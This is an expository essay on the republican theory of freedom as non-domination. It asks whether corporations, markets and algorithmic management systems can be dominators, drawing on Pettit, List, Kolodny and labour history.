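# Corporations and AI systems as possible dominators in the republican theory of freedom

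## What domination is, and why republicans say the dominator must be an agent

In the republican theory of freedom, domination means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, even if the other never uses that power. The theory goes back to the Roman republic, where *dominatio* meant a master's hold over a slave, and writers from Machiavelli to the American founders drew on it. Its present-day defenders, the neorepublicans, are chiefly the philosopher Philip Pettit, the historian Quentin Skinner and the political theorist Frank Lovett. They hold that people are free to the extent that they are secure against domination, and they call this freedom non-domination.

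Most neorepublicans add that only an agent, roughly something that acts on purpose, can hold such power. It is not obvious that the agent must be human. Companies make decisions, and software now sets people's hours and ends their contracts. Markets and laws shape people's lives without deciding anything. Whether any of these can dominate depends on what domination is and why republicans say the dominator must be an agent.

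### The slaveholder who never interferes

The standard example is a slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone. The law lets him whip them whenever he likes, but he is kindly or lazy, so they mostly do as they please. Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture on liberty set the terms of the modern debate, took people to be free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. By that measure, these slaves have a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gets better over the years at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. On Berlin's view, this slave becomes freer over time, even though only his skill at pleasing his master has changed.

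Republicans answer that this slave is better off than the slave of a brutal master but no more free. He does everything by his master's permission, which the master can withdraw at any time. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

Berlin had used a similar argument against Thomas Hobbes, who held that an obstacle takes away a person's freedom only if it blocks what the person wants to do. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) recounts Berlin's objection that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close an option at will. If a prisoner cannot become free by adjusting his wishes, it is hard to see how a slave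 could become free by flattering his master. Pettit had already written that nobody gets free by "cozying up to the powerful", in an article quoted in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017).

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is only a grander name for secure non-interference. They ask what a slave lacks if his master is so kind that he will almost certainly never interfere. Republicans reply that the two ideals call for different remedies. Someone who wants only a low risk of interference can work on the master's character, while someone who wants non-domination has to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence on it. This shows that the ideals are distinct, but not that the slave's complaint is mainly about freedom. Slavery is a poor case for settling that question because so much is wrong with it at once. The philosopher Niko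 Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about being ranked as another person's inferior, an alternative that matters a good deal when the master is not a person.

### Pettit's definition, in 1997 and 2012

In his book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination in three clauses, on a page to which Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, also refers. One party dominates another to the extent that

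1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. its interference would be arbitrary, and
3. the interference would affect certain choices open to the other.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, someone who crushes a bicycle removes the option of riding it, someone who attaches a fine to riding it replaces that option with a costlier one, and someone who persuades a gullible owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option. An ordinary offer of a reward is not interference, because a person who can refuse it keeps every option they had and gains another.

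Domination is defined as a capacity to interfere because a slaveholder dominates his slaves even if he never interferes with them. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets everyone talk freely at election time. Pettit says the worker has latitude but lacks liberty.

"Arbitrary", the term that has caused more trouble, means unchecked. It does not mean random, because a slave who can predict his master perfectly is still a slave. Nor does it mean unjust, because applying the definition would then require a complete theory of justice. Pettit therefore switched to "uncontrolled" in *On the People's Terms* (2012). According to Jaarte's summary in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, A dominates a choice that B would otherwise have if and only if A can interfere with it in a manner that B does not control. To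 control the interference, B must have enough influence to determine the direction it takes.

Pettit illustrates control with the example of a locked drinks cabinet. A woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. If he refuses to return it that evening, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her terms. He would dominate her if he kept the key for reasons of his own, even kind ones, because on Pettit's view good motives are no substitute for an outside check.

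Neorepublicans disagree about how power must be checked. For Lovett, power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. Pettit requires that the people subject to power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. The two accounts differ most over something that applies fixed, published rules that the people under them had no part in making, which could count as non-dominating on Lovett's account but not on Pettit's.

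### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

The third clause has to be limited to "certain choices" because many people have the power to interfere in someone's minor choices, for example by taking the café seat they were hoping for. Pettit distinguishes the domination of a single choice from the more serious domination of a person, which requires power over the basic liberties. These are the choices people must be able to make to function as equals in their society.

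He picks them out by asking which choices everyone could have together. People must be able to both exercise and enjoy them at the same time. The first condition rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. The second rules out a liberty to address a meeting whenever one wishes, which is useless when everybody uses it at once. The remaining choices include speech, religion, association, movement, owning and trading property, and changing jobs. The list changes with technology and custom, so a citizen of ancient Rome would have had a different one. Jaarte, following Pettit's use of the economist Amartya Sen, adds the material basis for a life without shame, which means enough income for food, healthcare and housing.

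Power over one basic liberty tends to spread to others. Jaarte gives the example of a landlord who can evict a tenant at will when she has nowhere else to go. His power is initially over her housing, but if ballots are not secret, he can also tell her how to vote.

Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. He does not ask for total protection, which is impossible. The test concerns people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a timid person with nothing to fear passes, while a slave fails even if he is defiant. Law will usually have to supply the protection, but Pettit allows that social norms, or a powerful person's fear of disgrace, are sometimes enough.

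Lovett and Pettit (2019) argue in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that the eyeball test cannot be used to infer a dominator wherever people have reason to cringe. The test measures whether someone has enough protection against a power to interfere, once it is settled on other grounds that somebody has that power. They compare it to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which tells a parent whether the child is over the measles only if the child had measles in the first place.

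### Why the dominator must be an agent

Pettit stated the agent requirement in *Republicanism*, writing that "a dominating party will always be an agent" (quoted in Jaarte) and cannot be a mere system or network.

The usual defence of the agent requirement is that a claim of domination is a complaint against others. Storms and diseases ruin lives, but nobody can sensibly resent them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives this as the reason weather dominates people only metaphorically. The argument shows that domination has to be social, but not that the dominator has to be an agent. Laws, customs and markets are also social, since people made them and could change them. A complaint about them might be a complaint against other people even if there is no single dominator. The encyclopedia entry leaves the question open at this point.

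A better argument starts from the doorkeeper. The slave was unfree because his choices depended on someone else's will, and nobody can depend in that way on something that has no will. Pettit treats natural obstacles as a different kind of problem. A person kept at home by illness lacks the capacity to travel, so the question of whether anyone controls the choice does not yet arise. Pettit still wants the state to remedy such obstacles, partly because sickness and poverty leave people at the mercy of others, but he does not count the obstacles themselves as dominators. This argument concerns what unfreedom is, and it is as strong as the reading of slavery behind it. Anyone who thinks the slave's problem was his standing in society, or how few options he had, can resist it.

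Requiring the dominator to be an agent also keeps the theory from counting everyone as unfree because of tyrants who do not exist. Pettit distinguishes between its being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone and its being possible *that* such an agent will one day appear. Only an existing agent dominates, while the chance that one will appear is a risk that people should worry about in proportion to its probability.

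The agency requirement does not rest on blame. Jaarte describes a gentle giant who lives beside an unprotected village and could trample it whenever he liked. On the republican view, he dominates the villagers even though he has done nothing wrong and may wish he were smaller.

A dominator must be able to choose and must know what he can do. Lovett and Pettit define freedom as the absence of anyone with an uncontrolled ability to interfere "voluntarily". Markoc (2011), in *A Critique of the Republican Conception of Freedom*, makes the same point by referring to a capacity to interfere intentionally. Pettit's 2026 paper adds the condition about knowledge. Suppose a woman has unknowingly inherited the debt owed on her neighbour's house. She has the material means to ruin him but, in Pettit's terms, not yet the power to interfere, because she cannot use at will something she does not know she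 has. Whether the neighbour knows makes no difference, because people can be dominated for years and find out only afterwards. Kolodny replies that ignorance is a weak barrier and that such powers tend to come to light. Pettit grants this, but says it makes domination likely in the future and does not show that it exists now.

### What counts as an agent

Pettit's 2026 account of agency, which he regards as standard, has three conditions. An agent represents its environment, has one or more goals, and acts on those representations to reach its goals, reliably though not infallibly, across some range of changes in its surroundings.

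None of these conditions mentions a human being, a body, a brain or consciousness. Republicans have long relied on this without emphasising it. Besides the slaveholder, one of their standard examples of a dominator is an imperial state that governs its colony leniently. The employer in Pettit's example is "perhaps an individual, perhaps a corporate body". Neorepublicans accept that such group agents, organised collectives with their own goals and judgements, can be dominators.

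In 2019 Lovett and Pettit reserved the notion of a will for agents that can work out what to do across an open-ended range of situations. Pettit has since set that restriction aside. He now also counts what he calls plan-taking agents, which have a ready response for each of a limited set of circumstances and need only recognise which one has come up. His example is a team of lifeguards with one drill for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. He writes that they would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited say over who may swim.

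Read literally, this definition of agency may include too much. A thermostat registers the temperature, has something like a goal, and acts to reach it. But it isn't a dominator, because it cannot affect anyone's basic liberties and has no understanding of any power it might have. If agency requires so little, whether an agent counts as a dominator depends mostly on the other conditions for domination.

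### Three positions on dominators that are not human

Pettit's definitions imply that some nonhuman things are agents, and that those with uncontrolled power over people's basic liberties dominate them in their own right. His examples are states, companies and councils. A machine that met the same conditions would also dominate people.

Another position holds that domination doesn't require an agent. Jaarte argues that domination is objectionable because it damages people's standing, and that uncoordinated people can do the same damage without forming an agent. Republicans already accept that domination can occur without anyone being to blame, and he sees no principled reason for them not to accept domination without an agent too. Others make similar claims about markets, or about law and custom. But Jaarte relies on the eyeball test to show that domination is present, and Lovett and Pettit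 deny that it can show this. If they are right about their own test, he needs a separate argument that a scattered crowd can have a power to interfere at all.

The remaining position is that the dominator is always a human being behind the system. Neorepublicans already take this view of social structures. On what the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan calls the facilitation view, laws and norms give agents the power to dominate but do not themselves dominate. Applied to machines, this means that software is a tool and the complaint is against whoever owns or runs it. A strict version would treat companies the same way and direct the complaint at their directors and shareholders, which is further than Pettit goes. Anyone who holds this position has to identify the human in each case and show that this person knows of the power and could use it.

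The same facts can fit all three possibilities. The encyclopedia's entry on domination describes an algorithm that decides the workloads, hours and dismissals of warehouse and delivery workers, usually with no way for them to contest the result. Perhaps the algorithm is an agent and has become their master. Perhaps, as the entry presents it, the workers face the same troubles as people who have a master, but no one is their master. Or perhaps their master is still the firm or its managers, as it was before the software was introduced.

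Kolodny's alternative would settle this dispute, because he holds that a person can be inferior only to another natural person and that ranking someone below a collective is "a kind of category mistake". If the slave's real grievance was inferiority, no company or machine could give anyone the same grievance. Pettit accepts the point about ranking but denies that ranking was the main grievance. In his view, the slave objected first of all to being within another's power, and that complaint applies whatever kind of thing the other is.

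Pettit's definition and the agent requirement together give four questions to put to any candidate, human or not.

1. Is the candidate an agent? It must represent the world, have goals, and act on its representations to reach them.
2. Can it interfere in basic liberties? It must be able to remove, replace or misrepresent options that people need in order to live as equals, and it must be aware that it can.
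3. Could it choose otherwise? Power to interfere at will includes the power to hold back, so something that can only ever do one thing has no such power, however much harm it does.
4. Do those affected control its power? A check counts only if it would hold when the candidate wanted to interfere, and on Pettit's version the people subject to the power must have a share in directing it.

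## The corporation as an agent: a vote whose result no member supports

Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List have developed a theory of group agency on which some organisations, though not all, can themselves dominate people. A complaint of domination against such a company is therefore not just a complaint against its directors or owners, as it would be if only human beings could dominate. The theory starts from a vote whose result no member supports.

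### Three worker-owners and a safety device

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a worker-owned company whose members can either take a pay rise or spend the money on a device that guards against electrocution. They agree to decide by asking whether the danger is serious, whether the device works, and whether each of them can bear the loss of pay. A worker who answers yes to all three questions will favour buying the device, and any other worker will oppose it.

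| Worker | Serious danger? | Device works? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no |
| B | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (3 to 0) |

Each worker doubts one premise, which is enough reason to reject the sacrifice, so none of them has reasoned badly. But each doubts a different premise, so the other two outvote the doubter on each one. The company keeps the pay rise if the workers vote directly on the sacrifice, but gives it up if they vote on each premise and the chair draws the conclusion that follows. In the second case, the chair can truthfully say that the company intends to forgo the money, although no worker yet intends it. The workers will then do their parts, but only because the company has already decided.

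The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found the same pattern in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges may find that there was a contract, and two that there was a breach, while only one finds both. In Pettit's version, not even one member accepts the result.

Overruling all its members, perverse as that may seem, keeps the company's decision consistent with its stated beliefs. Otherwise the company would be on record as believing that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable, yet it would refuse to buy the device and could not give a safety inspector a coherent reason why.

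Pettit argues that a company can't avoid the problem by never voting on premises, because its old decisions become premises for new ones. His example is a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants to cut other programmes to pay for defence, another wants to cut defence to pay for other programmes, and a third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's views are consistent, but majority votes commit the party to spending more on both without raising taxes. An electorate can hold that combination of views in an opinion poll without anyone being at fault, but a party that campaigned on it would be ridiculed.

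Once the workers see what conclusion their votes imply, they could reject it and keep the company's views consistent by deciding that the danger isn't serious after all. But an organisation that dropped its earlier commitments whenever they became inconvenient could not make a credible plan. Pettit concludes that any group with a lasting purpose has to "collectivize reason", which means keeping its own judgements consistent even when they depart from what its members think.

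### What the impossibility theorem proves

Perhaps the trouble lies with majority voting, and a cleverer rule would avoid it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can, given some modest-looking demands. They consider rules that take in every member's judgements on a set of connected propositions and return a set of judgements for the group. Each member is rational in a strong sense. Their judgements are complete, meaning that for every proposition on the agenda they accept either it or its negation. Their judgements are also consistent, so they never accept both, and deductively closed, so they accept anything on the agenda that follows from what they already accept. List and Pettit ask for a rule that makes the group's judgements equally orderly and meets three conditions:

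- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No such rule exists. The theorem holds for any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two independent propositions P and Q, the claim "P and Q", and its denial. An example with three people shows why.

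| Person | P | Q | P and Q | Not both P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |

Two people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies the P it rejected. A group with an even number of members can fail more simply: if its members split evenly over "P and Q", that claim and its denial get the same number of votes.

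This result about voting rules shows that a group can't guarantee coherent views without giving something up. List and Pettit go through the options, and some of them leave the group with no views distinctively its own. By itself, the result doesn't show that any group has a mind or that groups usually disagree with their members.

A group can give up universal domain and rely on its members to hold compatible views. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can stand in a line so that, on every issue, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. The group's views are then those of the person in the middle. The three worker-owners can't line up like this because each premise has a different lone dissenter, and all three dissenters would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

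A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person decide. Many companies come close to this, since their directors have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent unless shareholders revolt. If a company's judgements are just those of one director, the sceptic is right about that company, and a complaint against it is a complaint against the director.

A group that gives up completeness requires very broad support for its judgments and accepts that some questions will go unanswered. With *k* issues on the agenda, the group avoids contradiction if it endorses only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. The worker-owners have four issues, so they would need more than three quarters, which for three people means unanimity. They would turn down the sacrifice and have no view on any of the premises. List and Pettit think most groups would get almost nothing done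 under such a rule.

Under each of these arrangements, at least one member shares every view the group holds. If a group instead gives up systematicity, voting only on the premises and letting the conclusion follow, its views can be coherent even though no member holds all of them. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most debatable of their conditions, since a group may have good reason to treat some propositions as more basic than others. Later theorems establish similar results under weaker conditions.

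### From coherent judgements to an agent

A group can make coherent judgements without being an agent. On this point Pettit argues mainly against the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that ascribing a belief to a group is only a way of ascribing it to its members. On Quinton's view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. The pay vote is a counterexample, because the company accepts what all its members reject.

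More recent accounts of shared intention, such as Michael Bratman's, require more than matching attitudes. You and I share an intention to do something if each of us intends that we do it, partly because the other does, and all this is common knowledge between us. Pettit agrees that groups depend on such understandings, but he doesn't think they are enough to make a group an agent. The members might all understand that the group's view is whatever the majority votes for on the day, and the group would then be as incoherent as the party with its unfunded spending. An agent must be able to revise its beliefs when the evidence or its other beliefs require it, and to act on the revised beliefs.

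A company that reasons from its premises does this, within the range of its purposes. Pettit rejects several grounds for saying that it only looks like an agent. If real beliefs need some special mental material, he replies that brain tissue doesn't seem to be inherently mental either. If an agent must not be working by remote control, the company qualifies because it forms its judgements through its own procedures. If beliefs get their content from evolution or training, the company's can get theirs from the words in which its members state them. Pettit also denies that he is counting the same people twice. The company can't exist without members, but it can reach judgements that all of them reject, so it has to be counted as a separate agent.

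A company can have its own judgements without a group spirit. If someone copied all the members, with their individual judgements and their willingness to follow the procedure, the copy would include the company's judgements too. According to Pettit, such an agent has no perception or memory of its own, and it can only be for or against a claim, not more or less confident in it. He calls companies persons because they can state their commitments and answer for them, but persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Pettit (2023) also applies the theory to states.

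In most companies, the members don't vote on everything. Pettit allows that members can endorse a procedure merely by not using their power to contest it or leave. This is weak endorsement from someone who can't afford to leave. It may be enough to make the organisation an agent, but it wouldn't show that its members control it.

### List's argument from social science

List (2021), who also compares group agents with AI systems, holds that corporations, courts and states can act on goals of their own. He argues that we should generally believe in whatever our best scientific explanations require, which is also why we believe in electrons. Social scientists explain a good deal by treating firms as pursuing profit and states as pursuing security. If they can't replace these explanations with ones about individuals without losing something, then social science requires group agents, and we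 should generally believe in them too. This argument doesn't depend on any particular vote.

To predict that an airline will cut its fares when a rival enters a route, an economist needs to know the airline's costs and aims, but not who sits on its pricing committee. The prediction may hold even if every member is replaced. But this shows only that treating the airline as an agent is convenient, just as physicists find it convenient to treat surfaces as frictionless although no surface is. The argument depends on the stronger claim that an account of the individuals and their arrangements would miss something, which critics dispute.

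The philosopher Lars Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps predict or explain their behaviour. He argues that List and Pettit underrate strategic interaction between members. In the pay vote, for example, all three workers oppose the sacrifice, and any of them can prevent it by lying. Worker A believes that the danger is serious, but if A says otherwise, that premise fails by two votes to one and the company keeps the pay rise. In that case, one could predict the company's decision from what the workers wanted, but not from their honest views on the premises.

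This is a serious objection to the example as Pettit tells it, but even after A lies, the company's views differ from its members'. The company now officially holds that the danger isn't serious, although two of its three members believe it is, and it may refuse other safety measures for that reason. Lying is also easiest in a small group where everyone votes on everything. In a large company, engineers may assess the danger, a purchasing department the device, and accountants the cost. People who settle one premise may not know what the others will say, or have any stake in the conclusion. The company can then easily reach a decision that nobody wanted. Moen could still answer that a full account of the engineers and accountants would explain the decision.

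Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is a fiction. A fiction can be useful, and Moen doesn't deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do. But it matters to republicans whether the agent is real, because a fictional agent can't have power over anyone. If Moen is right, anyone who complains of domination by a company has to name the people who hold that power.

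### Companies as networks of contracts

Economists often reach a similar view in a different way. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts among individuals, such as workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders. They compared its behaviour to a market's and warned against thinking of it as a person with motives.

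Pettit's essay *Two Fallacies about Corporations* (2015) treats this denial of corporate agency as an error. Contracts can explain how people joined a company without settling whether they form an agent together. Some contracts only exchange goods for money. Others commit people to a procedure for setting goals, making judgements and acting on them, and people who follow such a procedure can make up an agent. A wheat market has prices, but it is not an agent because it has no procedure for choosing goals.

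Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents. One can ask a company why it didn't buy the safety device, point out that its answer contradicts last year's report, and expect it to change one or the other. If a spokesperson promises a delivery on the company's behalf and then resigns, the company still owes the goods. This counts against the reply, from defenders of the contract view, that the spokesperson is just another individual doing a job under contract.

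Pettit's reply is compatible with much of the economists' picture. It doesn't show that every registered company is an agent, and a shell company that exists only to hold its owner's money probably isn't one. An unregistered partnership with a working decision procedure may be one. Legal personhood is therefore a poor guide to whether something could be a dominator.

### Why the company's power is not the sum of its managers' powers

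Suppose the three worker-owners also employ an apprentice, who has no vote. They decide whether to keep her by voting on whether trade is falling, whether dismissing her would save enough money, and whether they could manage without her. If their answers follow the pattern of the pay vote, the company dismisses her although all three would rather she stayed. The owners' goodwill does not protect her, whereas a slave could hope to protect himself by winning his master's favour.

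Her dismissal closes off an option that matters for her basic liberties, at least if she has few other ways to earn a living. The company knows it can do this, in the sense that its members have reported it and its procedures take account of it. It could also have chosen otherwise by revising one of its premises. So it meets the conditions for having power to interfere, and she has no control over how it uses that power.

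The three owners also have power over her. In a company this small, any one of them could save her job by giving a false answer about one premise. But none of them can dismiss her alone, and in a large company with separate departments, there may be nobody who could knowingly save her job. The company's power is not the sum of its managers' private powers, because managers can dismiss workers only through their positions. If they all resigned and were replaced, their power over the workers would end, but the company's would continue.

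The company's power still depends on people. Pettit insists that natural persons come first, because it is always up to a human being whether to act in the company's name or their own. A company needs willing officers, just as a large slaveholder needed overseers. An officer with discretion over the apprentice's hours may dominate her too. Defenders of the human-only position are therefore right to look for people, but wrong to assume that they will always find someone whose will the company's decision expresses.

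In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) similarly argues that the responsibility of some groups doesn't reduce to that of their members. He argues that recognising this can close "responsibility gaps", where a group causes harm but its members aren't responsible enough to account for it. A republican who refused to count companies as dominators could face a similar gap. The apprentice would be in someone's power in every practical respect, but there might be no individual she could direct her complaint to.

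The company imposed a pay sacrifice that none of its three owners wanted, but whether it also dominates them is a separate question. In his 2026 paper, Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for states. People who dislike a decision should have good reason to think it went against them by bad luck, and not necessarily because of a hostile will. They have that reason when they share equally in an adequate system of control that would have produced the decision even without any hostility. If the test carries over to companies, this one passes it with respect to its owners, since each had an equal say in a procedure they had all accepted. The apprentice had no say, which counts against the company on Pettit's account of control, though perhaps not on Lovett's.

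### Why companies should have fewer rights than people

Even if companies are agents, and in Pettit's thin sense persons, it doesn't follow that they should have the rights of persons. Assuming that it does is the other error that *Two Fallacies about Corporations* identifies. An entity that can make commitments and answer for them is qualified to sign contracts and be sued, but that ability doesn't give it the interests that human rights protect.

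In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit rely on normative individualism, the view that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures. On this view, a company should have whatever rights serve people, such as the right to own property, and no others. If a right turns out to harm people, legislators can withdraw it without wronging the company. List and Pettit also have a republican reason for caution, because a company may be richer and longer-lived than any of the people it deals with, and each right it gains can add to its power over them.

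In the theory of domination, a company can therefore be a dominator in its own right but not a victim in its own right. Pettit's 2026 paper assumes that if the domination of a collective matters at all, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in the group.

Critics argue that Pettit's account of corporate responsibility implies that companies ought to have the vote, which almost nobody believes. Pettit bases that responsibility on autonomy, the capacity to make value judgements, and self-control, and these capacities also seem to qualify adults to vote. List and Pettit can answer that the capacities are necessary for having the vote but don't explain why people are owed it. People are owed a vote because the laws will affect their lives. A company's members already vote on that basis, and a further vote for the company would give some of them extra influence.

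Some arguments for corporate rights don't depend on treating companies as persons. When the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' independent political spending in *Citizens United* (2010), the majority relied largely on citizens' right to speak through associations. That argument treats a company's speech as its members' speech. The pay vote is a reason to doubt this, since a company can take a position that all its members reject.

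### Can anyone be a company's inferior?

Kolodny's view that the slave's real grievance was inferiority would make much of this unnecessary. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), as Pettit reports it, he traces our dislike of being ranked below others to the pecking orders of other social animals. Someone can rank as an inferior by being in another's power, by having less power than others over third parties, or by getting less respect than others for no good reason. The inequality also has to register with the people involved, in that the stronger party uses or welcomes their power, or the weaker party responds with fear or gratitude. It is less objectionable, or not at all, if it is brief, limited to a few settings, or easy to escape.

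Kolodny agrees that a collective can have a will. He says that a state's coordinated and structured decisions are enough to give it one, and he allows that being subject to such a will may be objectionable. But he thinks that only a natural person can rank above another, so on his view the apprentice can't be the company's inferior.

The apprentice might be the inferior of the people who run the company. Kolodny takes this view of the state, which he says is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Citizens can object to ranking below the officials who make its decisions. His account fits the worker-owned company in one respect, since the owners have votes and the apprentice doesn't. But she would have had the same complaint if they had voted directly on her dismissal and kept her on. Her lower rank doesn't explain how she could lose her job by a decision that none of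 her superiors favoured.

Pettit regards power as the more basic grievance. His example is the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If the problem is subordination, Pettit says, Torvald can solve it by being entirely well disposed towards Nora and refusing to use or endorse his power, or Nora can solve it by refusing to submit. If the problem is domination, Torvald's goodwill does not solve it, and the law has to take his power away.

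Pettit overstates this. On his own summary of Kolodny, the weaker party's fear or gratitude is enough to make her subordinate, so Torvald's restraint wouldn't free Nora if she still feared him or was grateful for his kindness. Both of them would have to change. The objection still holds in that weaker form, and it applies especially strongly to companies. A company's managers might all be modest people who dislike having power, and its workers might all be defiant. No one would then be anyone's inferior because of that power, but the company could still dismiss whomever it liked.

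Kolodny's main argument against counting collectives as dominators is that domination would then be everywhere and no reform could help, because any large enough set of people could gang up on any individual. Simpson had made a similar argument in 2017. Pettit answers that most of these groups aren't agents. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists, and so no power as a group to do it. A company does have a standing procedure for deciding what to do, so republicans can count it as a dominator without having to count every crowd.

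Kolodny also argues, more narrowly, that if the people as a whole can check the state, they can harm an individual just by ceasing to check it, which leaves the state free to harm him. Pettit replies that the people can have a plan for checking the state without having a plan for ceasing to check it, just as drivers follow the rules of the road without having a plan for jointly abandoning them. This reply is plausible for an electorate of millions, but it is harder to apply to a company's shareholders, who hold regular meetings at which they can replace the directors who were restraining the company.

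## The employer in a competitive market: firm, owners, or the market itself

A company that is an agent in its own right can dominate its workers, but most companies have competitors, and competition limits what they can do. Suppose a woman packs boxes in a warehouse. She works at will, as most private-sector employees in the United States do, so the firm can dismiss her at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. She can quit just as freely, and several nearby warehouses hire packers on similar terms. She has no savings, land or business to live on.

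Republicans and their critics disagree about who dominates the worker. Pettit says it is the firm, or the managers who run it. Others say it is everyone who owns warehouses, farms and factories, since she has to work for one of them, or the market, which constrains the firm as well. Owners may also dominate her without ever acting together, because the state and prevailing norms uphold the power of each. The answer affects what would free her. A law against unfair dismissal would help if the firm dominates her, but it would do little if the market does.

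### The firm and its managers

*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper that defends Pettit's answer, explains the firm's power by comparing what each side loses if they part. If the packer leaves, she loses her wages until she finds another job, as well as the reputation and contacts she has built at work. Her next boss is then much like the last one. The firm can usually replace her cheaply. Her contract adds to the firm's power because employment contracts rarely spell out everything a worker must do, so managers decide the rest. She may have two dominators at work. The owners decide what the warehouse ships and whether it stays open, while her supervisor decides how fast she packs and what she wears.

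O'Shea (2019), in *Are Workers Dominated?*, argues that neither the worker's consent to her contract nor the protection of the law is enough to keep this power in check. People have sometimes sold themselves into slavery, even for good reasons, and their consent did not limit the master's power afterwards. The law may forbid discrimination and set a minimum wage, but it leaves the pace of work and the content of jobs largely to employers. Legal rights are also hard to enforce where unions are weak and employers can retaliate. O'Shea cites a temporary worker at a supermarket distribution centre whose managers cancelled shifts at short notice and used the prospect of a permanent job to make people work faster.

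Whether a dismissal counts as interference is harder to settle. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that a firm has no more authority over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer, since firing a worker is like taking one's business to another shop. Pettit holds that an ordinary offer does not interfere with anyone, so a firm that dismisses a worker could claim that it has only stopped making her an offer. But he makes an exception for a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine, because the refusal leaves the patient worse off than people can normally expect to be.

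O'Shea objects that employers and workers have never agreed on what workers can normally expect. In the film *Two Days, One Night* (2014), a boss tells a worker that a colleague won't lose his job if she returns, because the firm just won't renew his contract. She answers that this is the same thing. Agreement could make matters worse, because once employers had dismissed people at will for long enough, workers would expect nothing else, and dismissal would stop counting as interference.

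The problem is less acute for someone who already has a job. The packer and the firm both expect her to work next week. If her supervisor threatens to fire her if she speaks at a rally, he attaches a penalty to speaking, which most people would call interference. But O'Shea would rather drop interference from the definition of domination. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily determine whether the other has the material, social or political capability to function as an equal citizen. The only employer in a remote town could dominate people in this way merely by refusing to hire them. The packer's firm has less power, since other warehouses are hiring and no single firm decides whether she can eat or keep her home.

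A choice of employers does not reassure everyone. O'Shea quotes the writer Ivor Southwood, who worked in a series of insecure manual jobs and compared workers like himself to a prisoner whose jailer tosses him the keys to identical cells.

### Gourevitch's many masters

According to *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch 2015), the idea that a worker can be free to leave every boss and still have a master goes back to the Knights of Labor, the largest American labour organisation of the nineteenth century. In 1887 the Knights organised sugar cane workers around Thibodaux, Louisiana. Most were black, and many worked for the same people who had once owned them as slaves. Some earned 50 cents a day, which employers paid in tickets that only the plantation stores accepted. The Knights demanded higher wages in real money, and one local organiser hoped soon to lease a plantation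 and run it as a cooperative. When thousands of workers went on strike in November, the state militia broke the strike, and white vigilantes then killed strikers and their families over three days.

The Knights of Labor thought that wage labour, though different from slavery, was also a relation of mastery, because people without property had to work for someone who had it. Their remedy was for workers to own and manage their workplaces together, and they founded roughly 500 producers' cooperatives.

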